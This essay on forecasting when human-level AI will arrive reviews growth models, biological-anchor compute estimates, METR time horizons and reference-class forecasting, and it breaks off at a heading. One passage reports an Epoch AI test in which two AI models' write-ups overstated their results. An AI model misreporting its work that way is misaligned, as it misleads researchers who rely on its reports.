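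The usual explanation for the pattern is a feedback loop. For most of history, more food meant more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas produced more food. The loop weakened in the twentieth century, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Growth in the world economy peaked in the 1960s. For the simple equation to reach infinity in 2047, with *B* at 0.55, output would have had to grow by 6% or 7% in 2020, about twice the actual rate before the pandemic.

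Davidson took up the question in a second report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). It defines explosive growth as 30% a year, fast enough to double the world economy in under three years. If AI could replace human workers, including researchers, the old loop would start again, because a richer economy could build more computers and run more AI workers without needing the human population to grow. Many standard growth models produce explosive growth if money can buy any number of workers. Davidson concluded that explosive growth was plausible this century and that economists had no good grounds for ruling it out.

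Davidson also set out the case against. Income per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for a century and a half, through electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers. At any point in that time, a forecast of continued growth at the same rate would have been fairly accurate.

Many economists also expect bottlenecks. Suppose a product takes ten hours of work and AI learns to do nine of them instantly. Output per worker rises tenfold but then stops rising, because a person still has to work the tenth hour. Spread over 20 years, a tenfold rise is about 12% a year, which would be extremely fast but is well short of 30%. Those who expect explosive growth reply that AI and robots will eventually do the tenth hour too. They may be right, but their forecast then depends on much more capable AI that can lay pipes and care for the sick as well as write software.

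A separate problem is that nobody measured the ancient economy. Estimates of the world's population in 10,000 BC range from one million to ten million. The most widely used figures for income in Roman times assume that people in much of the world lived at about subsistence level, so that part of the curve is flat partly by assumption. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that these data are too poor to show a steady acceleration. Growth may instead have been slow and irregular for millennia and then jumped once, around the Industrial Revolution, for reasons historians still dispute.

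The records since 1700 are much better, and they are enough to show that the growth rate can rise more than tenfold. But predicting a date from a curve requires a regular pattern, and the evidence for that pattern comes mostly from the guesses about earlier periods.

Forecasts based on similar curves have failed before. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how the American historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal output to predict, in 1909, that progress would become a vertical line by 2025 at the latest. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation much like Roodman's to human population, and it implied that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within a decade of their paper, and when that date passed last month, a little over eight billion people were alive.

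The inventor Ray Kurzweil responds to such failures, as Fisher and Severini explain, by arguing that although every technology levels off, as coal did, another always takes over and grows faster. He expects the resulting "Singularity", in which human and machine intelligence merge, in the mid-2040s. Almost no evidence could count against a trend defended this way, because after each slowdown one can expect the next technology to make up for it.

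All these growth models forecast social change. They include no measure of what AI can do, so the best evidence against them would be another few decades of growth at 3%. For the same reason, someone who trusts them has no reason to revise the forecast date when a new AI model comes out.

### Computing power and the brain

The brain comparison bases forecasts of human-level AI on when computers will match the brain's processing speed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a human brain performs the equivalent of about ten trillion calculations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010, and AI to match people at about the same time. A supercomputer reached it in 2008, close to his forecast, but human-level AI did not arrive then. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, Moravec revised his forecast for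 human-level AI in 1999, to 2040. Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, used the same method in about 2000 and got the late 2020s.

A computer as fast as a brain is of little use without a program to run on it. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy, therefore estimates how much computation it would take to *train* a transformative model, meaning to adjust it on examples until it works, and when somebody could afford that much. The report measures computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as multiplications. Training GPT-3 took a few times 10²³ FLOP.

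Ajeya Cotra first supposes that a transformative model would perform about 10¹⁶ FLOP in the time it takes to process what a person takes in during one second. That is ten times Cotra's central estimate for the brain, to allow for less efficient design. In the neural networks of 2020, a model of that size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. This is slightly fewer than the number of connections between neurons in a brain. A larger model needs more examples to learn from, and research on smaller networks suggested how many more. The training bill is then

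FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples.

The middle term, which Cotra calls the *effective horizon length*, was the report's biggest source of uncertainty. It is how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. This is about a second for a model that predicts the next word and at most a few minutes for one that handles customer service calls. For a model that has to learn to run a company, it might be years, and each example would take millions of times more computation. Cotra thought that models trained on short tasks could take over at least 5% of the economically valuable work people do. But some abilities that matter for transforming the world may have evolved over whole generations, and there might be no quick way to train them.

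Because nobody knew which comparison was right, Cotra used six. Epoch AI lists them in a guide to the report.

| Training a transformative model would take about as much computation as... | Median estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| one human brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| a brain-sized network needs, if examples last seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| a brain-like model needs, with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
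| a brain-sized network needs, if examples last from about 20 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| a brain-sized network needs, if examples last from 12 days to 30 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| all animals with neurons have performed since neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| more than any of these | – | 10% |

The evolution estimate, which assumes about 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each with roughly the computing power of a nematode worm, is ten trillion times the lifetime estimate. Cotra gave the lifetime estimate little weight because machines rarely match nature's efficiency on the first attempt, and because it implied a substantial chance that a model no bigger than existing game-playing systems would already have transformed the world.

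Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Together, these trends multiply the effective computation available for the largest training run by about 2.5 each year. The weighted middle of the anchors is near 10³⁵ FLOP, about a trillion times GPT-3's training run. Growing a trillionfold at that rate takes 31 years, so counting from 2020 gives 2051.

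The full model starts faster and has some ceilings later on, but it gives almost the same result, with an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that Cotra's conservative assumptions moved the median to 2090 and the aggressive ones to 2040.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the prospect of human-level AI since the 1990s, thought that no choice of inputs could make the method work. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) presents the case through imaginary conversations with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. Yudkowsky argues that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount used by one is no guide to the amount needed by the other. A brain also runs on 20 watts, but nobody would use that figure to forecast how much power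 the first AGI will draw.

Yudkowsky breaks the date of AGI into how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power AGI requires at a given level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. Knowledge almost always increases, and researchers look for methods that need less computing power, so an estimate based on today's methods will predictably be too high. Cotra allowed for better algorithms by assuming that the computing power required would halve at a steady rate, but Yudkowsky thought this could not account for new ideas. If algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient since 2006, a researcher with 50 times the computing power should be able to match the AI of 2021 using the methods of 2006. Yudkowsky found that absurd, because some of the later results depended on techniques that nobody had in 2006.

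Supporters of the report reply that it estimates when developers could build transformative AI by brute force, using the methods of 2020 as they gradually became cheaper, and doesn't predict how they would actually build it. Epoch AI calls this estimate a "soft upper bound", because a cleverer method would only bring the date forward. This defence is reasonable, but supporters who make it concede much of Yudkowsky's point. If 2050 is closer to a latest date than to a central one, readers were wrong to treat it as an even-odds forecast, and Cotra encouraged that mistake by choosing 2050 as her median.

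Scott Alexander's *Open Thread 422* describes a related weakness that a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, later found in how Cotra estimated the gap in efficiency between brains and the AI of 2020. The estimate drew on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these had nothing to do with the state of AI, so they would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, even though the estimate was supposed to describe the methods of 2020.

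### What the report got wrong

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) checks Cotra's inputs against figures that John Crox assembled from Epoch AI's measurements. Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge of late dates, but the arithmetic is easy to follow. Between 2020 and 2025, the computation used in the largest training runs grew about 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. Multiplied together, that is a gain of 10.7 times a year, where Cotra had expected about 2.5.

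More than half of the shortfall comes from algorithms, for which Cotra had assumed an improvement of only about 30% a year. The main source was the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson also used, which implied that the compute needed halved every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress on such a narrow task would be faster than progress towards transformative AI, so lengthened the halving time. Later research found instead that efficiency improves slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious savings, and much faster at the frontier. Cotra had said that the estimate of algorithmic progress was the input with the least research behind it.

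In the simple calculation above, using the 16-month figure unaltered would have moved the date from 2051 to 2044. Using the measured rate of algorithmic progress moves it to 2036, and also correcting the growth in computation moves it to about 2032. Part of that growth came from longer training runs, which Cotra's model left out.

Other mistakes mattered less. The report assumed a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as much data. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that it needs about ten times as much, which would have made brain-sized models more expensive and the forecast date later. Alexander also thinks the shortest and longest horizons were both wrong. Models now do most tasks that take a person seconds, but they haven't transformed the economy, and most jobs consist of tasks that can be split into pieces of less than a year. Because these two errors are in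 opposite directions, removing both horizons hardly changes the median.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had earlier identified the deeper problem, which was that Cotra spread the anchors over 13 orders of magnitude but used single values for the price of computation and the rate of algorithmic progress. The model's stated uncertainty therefore came entirely from the biological anchors, even though an error in a growth rate could move the forecast date by 15 years. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates that many forecasters now use as their central estimates.

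Cotra's forecast erred in the direction Yudkowsky had predicted. Alexander argues, however, that the change of method Yudkowsky expected never came, and that AI has improved mostly through more computation and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra supposed. Whether that is right depends on what counts as a new method. Since 2024 developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer, and a figure for "algorithmic efficiency" can include many new ideas of that kind without showing that they were predictable. Still, Yudkowsky's argument gave no date, while a forecaster who had used Cotra's model in 2020 with the right growth rates would have got a date in the early 2030s, which few people then took seriously.

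Revised versions have given steadily earlier dates. Cotra's own median moved to 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), mostly because of further thought and discussion rather than events. In 2023 Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043. Crox put the newer measurements into Davidson's model and got full automation of the economy by about 2030. The faster growth rates alone moved the date only to late 2034. The rest of the change came from assuming that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, a figure with little hard evidence behind it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluation group METR, wrote that January forecasts of AI's programming ability already looked much too conservative.

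Strictly speaking, the 2050 forecast has not failed. Cotra defined transformative AI by the tenfold acceleration of growth it would cause if people used it wherever that was profitable. A system could do most office work in 2032 and still not meet that definition if builders, nurses and power stations remained the bottleneck. But the calculation leaves out those bottlenecks. It gives the year when a developer could afford to train the model, so it forecasts a capability and adds no time for people to start using it.

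## Extrapolating AI's own record

Cotra's largest errors were about how fast AI was improving, and many forecasters now start from that speed. They argue that the best guide to AI in 2027 and 2028 is AI in 2025 and 2026. The technology and the companies building it are mostly the same, and new measurements arrive every few weeks, whereas American factories switched to electricity only once. To extrapolate the record, a forecaster needs a quantity that has risen steadily for years and a reason to think that some level of it corresponds to the milestone.

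### METR's time horizon

Ordinary test scores don't give a long trend, because AI models soon get nearly full marks on any test and their scores can't be compared with scores on a harder one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR avoided this problem by rating every task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

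*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) combined three sets of tasks, ranging from single steps that take a programmer between one and 30 seconds to research problems on which an expert can make progress in eight hours. The researchers estimated each task's length from skilled people's working times and had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%.

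From 2019 to early 2025 the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, and by March 2025 it was about an hour. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. (Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months is slightly slower than that, but the two figures come from different tasks.)

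If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would pass a month of full-time work (about 170 hours) in September 2027 and a year's work (about 2,000 hours) in autumn 2028. At the old rate, it would reach a year's work in mid-2030.

### What 27 hours means

A model with a 27-hour horizon can't simply take over from an employee for three days, since it fails half the tasks of that length. In METR's first study, horizons at an 80% success rate were about a fifth as long as those at 50%. If that ratio still holds, the model's 80% horizon is five or six hours. Many jobs demand more than 80% reliability, but METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

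The tasks are also narrower than most work. When the researchers revised their first paper, they added "Software" to its title, which became *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Most of the tasks have answers that a computer can score, and METR found that models do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole. As Witkin complains in *Against the METR graph*, mistakes in the tasks rarely carry a heavy penalty, and the tasks don't involve working with anyone else.

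The November update included some tasks that call for more judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Another difficulty is that METR keeps running out of hard tasks. Most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When a model can do nearly all of them, the curve crosses 50% at a task length beyond the data. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of a 12-hour estimate with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Adding tasks helps, but it can change the trend. When METR (2026) revised the set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its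 estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 days to 89.

Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. This matters less for forecasts than it might seem. If everyone took twice as long as they should have, the true horizon would be 13.5 hours instead of 27, and every date in the extrapolation would be 3.6 months later, the time the horizon takes to double.

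Work inside AI companies provides a harder test. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR-style projections with figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff give to AI. The tasks that AI completes with 80% success are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and nine minutes long at Google. The projections are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some of the gap is expected, because METR's times are for a skilled person who is new to the project, and an expert who already knows the project can be up to ten times faster.

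A constant 40-fold gap would delay the extrapolation by only about 19 months. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. OpenAI's figures suggest faster progress at lower success rates. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that in March agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, while in October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. The task length at which they succeed 23% of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's original trend. AI may be improving at long tasks faster than it is becoming reliable at short ones.

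### The AI Futures Project's three anchors

The AI Futures Project at first used the time horizon to forecast the arrival of an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. But nobody knows how long a horizon such an AI would need, or whether any finite length would be enough. Kokotajlo had assumed a horizon of three years at 80% success. The AI Futures Project reported that in April 2026 Kokotajlo, impressed by the model Claude Opus 4.6, reduced this to one year. Kokotajlo estimated at the time that the horizon was doubling every four months, and at that rate the change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

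In August the group added two alternatives. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses three measures, called anchors, to estimate how much effective computation a company would need to build an automated coder. Effective computation counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. The model then simulates how quickly the leading company would reach that amount, including any help from AI along the way.

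They give the most weight to *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. Uplift is harder to measure than the time horizon, but it is easier to say roughly how much an automated coder would provide.

The remaining anchor is the revenue of the leading AI company. So far, revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. The forecasters extend that relationship to the revenue they think a company would have when it has just built an automated coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, and the forecasters assumed that growth would soon slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year.

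The three anchors gave similar dates, which the group found encouraging. This agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs. The forecasters admit that they may have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of a simple uplift model before setting the uplift inputs.

The forecasters also disagreed with each other. After they adjusted the model's output by judgment, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, whereas Lifland did not reach 90% until 2070.

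### Working through the uplift forecast

The simple uplift model needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model tracks the gain above 1. In Kokotajlo's version, this gain doubles every five months until uplift reaches 20, when the automated coder arrives. If uplift is *u* today, the wait in months is

5 × log₂(19 / (*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated present uplift at 2, a gain of 1. The gain has to double about 4.2 times to reach 19, which takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. Other estimates of present uplift give very different dates.

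| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Basis for the figure | Doublings needed | Months | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 | Average answer in a survey of Anthropic staff | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |

The forecast date moves by more than two and a half years depending on whose estimate of AI's current benefit the forecaster believes. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, because METR thought its study had understated the benefit, and he suspects that Anthropic's staff overestimate how much they benefit.

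The model's forecast is especially sensitive to present uplift when that uplift is small. Raising it from 1.04 to 1.08 brings the date forward by five months, as much as raising it from 2 to 3. Yet it would take a very large trial to tell whether AI makes programmers 4% or 8% faster.

The forecast depends more on the doubling time than on the finishing point. Shortening the doubling time from five months to 3.5 cuts the 21 months to 15, while raising the finishing uplift from 20 to about 32, the value the full AI Futures Model implies at the milestone, adds less than four months. Kokotajlo based the five months partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff put their uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. Taken literally, those answers mean that the gain doubled every two months. He lengthened this because one model had arrived ahead of Anthropic's usual trend and because other researchers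 thought progress was slower.

Surveys like these may be better evidence of how fast gains are growing than of how large they are. If staff always report three times their true gain, the exaggeration cancels out when one compares an earlier survey with a later one. It doesn't cancel out if growing enthusiasm has led them to exaggerate more.

### Whether the trend will continue

Many technologies improve along an S-curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as they approach a limit. The early part of an S-curve looks like exponential growth, so a forecaster can't tell from the data alone how much of the rise is left. Knowing that a limit exists doesn't help much with timing either. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip) held for more than 50 years.

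AI's progress may also consist of several S-curves. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* describes how AI helps build the next AI as a series of these curves, one for each kind of work. Early models could help with simple jobs, and by the time those gains run out, better models can help with harder ones. The combined curve could keep rising for a long time, or flatten if the next kind of work turned out to be much harder.

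*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from after METR's January revision, made a more specific prediction. It noted that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

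Some of the inputs can't keep growing as they have. The world's supply of AI computing power has increased a thousandfold since the start of 2022, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). It grew so fast partly because a large chip industry already existed and could switch from video-game chips to AI chips. The industry can make that switch only once, and another thousandfold increase would require a great many new factories.

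METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of its measure, gives an argument that the trend could also speed up. An AGI could presumably do tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so at some point the horizon should start to grow faster than exponentially. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 36 months, and the horizon becomes infinite in November 2029. If each doubling takes only 5% less time, the date is November 2032. METR warns that the AI Futures Model is highly sensitive to this choice and that there is little data to settle it.

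In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. The model had underestimated the pace of progress, and all of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

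Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, roughly estimates that researchers would have to work ten times as fast to double the rate of AI progress. AI improves through both more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress. Better algorithms depend on experiments as well as researchers' work, and if the two matter equally, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast, the square of two to three. Cotra raises the estimate to ten because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

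In the simple uplift model, an uplift of 10 would put the automated coder only five or six months away. Cotra's figure covers all research work, not just coding, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how much the forecast depends on whether METR was right.

Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also saw no major obstacle to another year of progress, but had little confidence in that conclusion. However, Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the feedback loop is weaker than it looks, because a company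 can't keep increasing its spending at such a rate.

Acceleration is also hard to distinguish from a single jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), thezvi observes that the public models alone could be read as showing steady progress apart from one leap, with Anthropic's Mythos model. Only the unreleased models make that reading hard to defend. Even so, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns that small differences in acceleration can move the date a lot.

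### Mathematics as a preview

Another way to use AI's record is to find the field where AI has advanced furthest and expect other fields to follow. In *Grant Sanderson*, a June 2026 interview with a maker of mathematics videos, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that mathematics is that field. Three years earlier, Patel had asked Sanderson whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson had expected winning gold to be one more test for AI to pass, and both now agreed that he had been right.

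By November Patel was much more confident. Earlier in the year Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* describes a video essay of 13 November in which Patel forecast that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes the essay's forecast that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

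That progress was fast. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao describing AI as good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems" in a long list, when it had helped solve about 50 of them and some 600 remained. In June Patel and Sanderson still discussed an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, as a future possibility. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's article *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). AI agents that do AI research still mostly tune settings and make other small adjustments, much as AI in mathematics once solved mainly the easy problems. Patel's argument implies that they won't stay at that stage for long.

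But AI has an unusual advantage in mathematics because a computer can check a proof easily and with certainty. Developers can therefore train a model on huge numbers of problems and reward it only for correct answers. Scientists often can't check a new idea so quickly. Patel, in *Terence Tao*, gives the example of Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre of the planets' orbits but assumed that the orbits were circles. His model predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older one, so an automatic test of accuracy would have rejected the better theory.

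AI research falls somewhere between the two. A computer can measure whether a new training method works, but only by training a model, which takes time and money. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) describes a test of whether AI models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Epoch AI reported that, even with thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and that both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results can't show whether AI had become more inventive.

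METR got a similarly modest result with a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six models each tried to improve on this, with up to $10,000 per attempt. The best two gained about 1% and 1.5%. At METR's very uncertain estimate of $2,500 for each 1%, people could have gained about 4% with the same money.

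The agents in these trials at least had a number to improve. In the two case studies of *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents worked on unpublished research questions and did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. These tests don't rule out rapid improvement, and AI would have done just as poorly on a similar test in mathematics a few years ago. But they do show that AI had not yet been as successful in AI research, the field that matters most for Patel's forecast, as it had been in mathematics.

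The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20% chance that, before 2029, AI would speed up its own development enough to become better than any human expert. The second forecast is easier to compare with Patel's forecast for 2030. Full automation is a more distant milestone if it includes physical work, because it then also depends on robots, and AI's success in mathematics is little guide to how soon those will come.

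## The dispute over which comparison is valid

Forecasters disagree about which past cases AGI resembles. One who treats it as another ambitious research goal gives it a chance of a few percent by 2036, while one who expects AI's recent trends to continue may put the chance well above half.

### One case, many classes

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right comparison the *reference class problem*. Suppose Maria, a 60-year-old who smokes and runs marathons, applies for life insurance. Among people her age, 8% of smokers die within five years, but only 2% of regular runners do. The insurer can't work out Maria's risk from those two figures. People who both smoke and run might die at a rate between those two, or at a higher rate than either group if hard exercise is dangerous for smokers.

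In the 1940s the philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For Maria, that would ideally be 60-year-olds who smoke and run. But if the insurer has had only four such customers, it has to use a wider class. It has good figures for smokers and for runners, but neither group contains all of the other, so Reichenbach's rule doesn't determine which to use.

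The rule doesn't help much with AGI either. The narrowest class, earlier AGIs, is empty. AGI also belongs to the classes of ambitious research goals, technologies that most industries could use, and abilities that computers have gradually acquired, but none of these classes contains the others.

Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that the problem also arises for people who define a probability as how strongly someone believes something, rather than as a frequency. On that definition, the insurer could settle on 5% without choosing a class. But a belief that doesn't have to fit any evidence is no guide to what premium to charge, and an insurer that wants its belief to fit the statistics has to decide which statistics to use. Hájek finds versions of the same problem in the other main accounts of probability, including the one that treats a probability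 as a physical tendency.

Hájek partly solves the problem by attaching a condition to every probability. Maria's risk is 8% given only that she smokes and 2% given only that she runs, and these statements don't conflict. But the insurer still has to quote her one price. Devanesan (2023) makes a similar point about medicine in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. A doctor may describe a prognosis as a personal degree of belief, but must still decide which facts about the patient should determine it.

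### How the outside view earned its reputation

In practice, people often find a reference class that works well enough. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect past statistics. They base their forecasts on plans and imagined scenarios, which makes them too optimistic.

*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) recounts how a team that included Kahneman set out to write a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that they needed 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert, who had ignored those teams when making the first estimate, recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools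 rarely used the curriculum.

Kahneman later wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that the accuracy of the second forecast was "surely a fluke". He claimed only that a properly chosen class gives a rough range to expect, which here was enough to show that the team's own estimates were far too low.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure called *reference class forecasting*. The forecaster first chooses a class of finished projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the new one. The forecaster then works out how the results of those projects were distributed and places the new project within that distribution. For British transport planning, Flyvbjerg used 172 road projects, 46 rail projects, and 34 bridges and tunnels. Half of the rail projects overran their budgets by more than about 40%, and a fifth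 by more than about 57%.

Planners first used these figures in 2004, for a tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for risks and optimism, bringing the total to about £320 million. Consultants calculated from the rail figures that the project needed £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) puts the tram's overrun at 52% in real terms. That figure is for the system the city finally built, so it doesn't exactly test the 2004 forecast, but it is fairly ordinary for a rail project.

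Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared 107 major projects and found that the average British overrun fell from 38% to 5% after the government adopted the method. Larger budgets can produce such a fall even if construction costs stay the same. A tram that costs £140 million overruns a £100 million budget by 40% but matches a £140 million budget. This still counts as a success, because the purpose of a cost forecast is to get the budget right.

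*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles and found generally positive results, as long as the past projects were similar enough to the new one. It also describes researchers who doubt that optimism causes most overruns and instead blame honest error and the complexity of large projects.

### Conditions that AI doesn't meet

Flyvbjerg and Budzier suggest starting with at least 20 to 30 similar past projects. Comparisons for AI usually have far fewer. The spread of electricity is a single case, Hanson's growth model contains two transitions, and Davidson's list of past research achievements has 11 entries, all of them successes.

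Small classes also give little warning of extreme results. Of 63 light rail projects in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's data, 6% (about four) overran by 143% or more. A forecaster with data on only ten of those projects might well have seen no overrun that large and assumed one couldn't happen.

Finding similar cases is an even bigger difficulty. Flyvbjerg considers the method most valuable for projects that are new to the people planning them but rely on well-known technology. Edinburgh's planners had no recent experience of building a tram, but planners in many other cities did, whereas nobody has built an AGI. Flyvbjerg admits that choosing a reference class is harder for unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss outcomes with no precedent.

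Construction planners also know that they usually underestimate costs, so they correct for this by raising their estimates. AI forecasters can't assume that everyone's dates are too early, since Cotra's 2020 report expected slower progress than occurred.

One lesson from construction does apply to AI forecasts. Planners like to think their project is special, and Flyvbjerg and Budzier warn that adjusting for its special features reintroduces the original bias unless objective evidence supports the adjustment. Likewise, someone who thinks AI will spread much faster than electricity should be able to point to a difference that others can measure.

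### Reference class tennis

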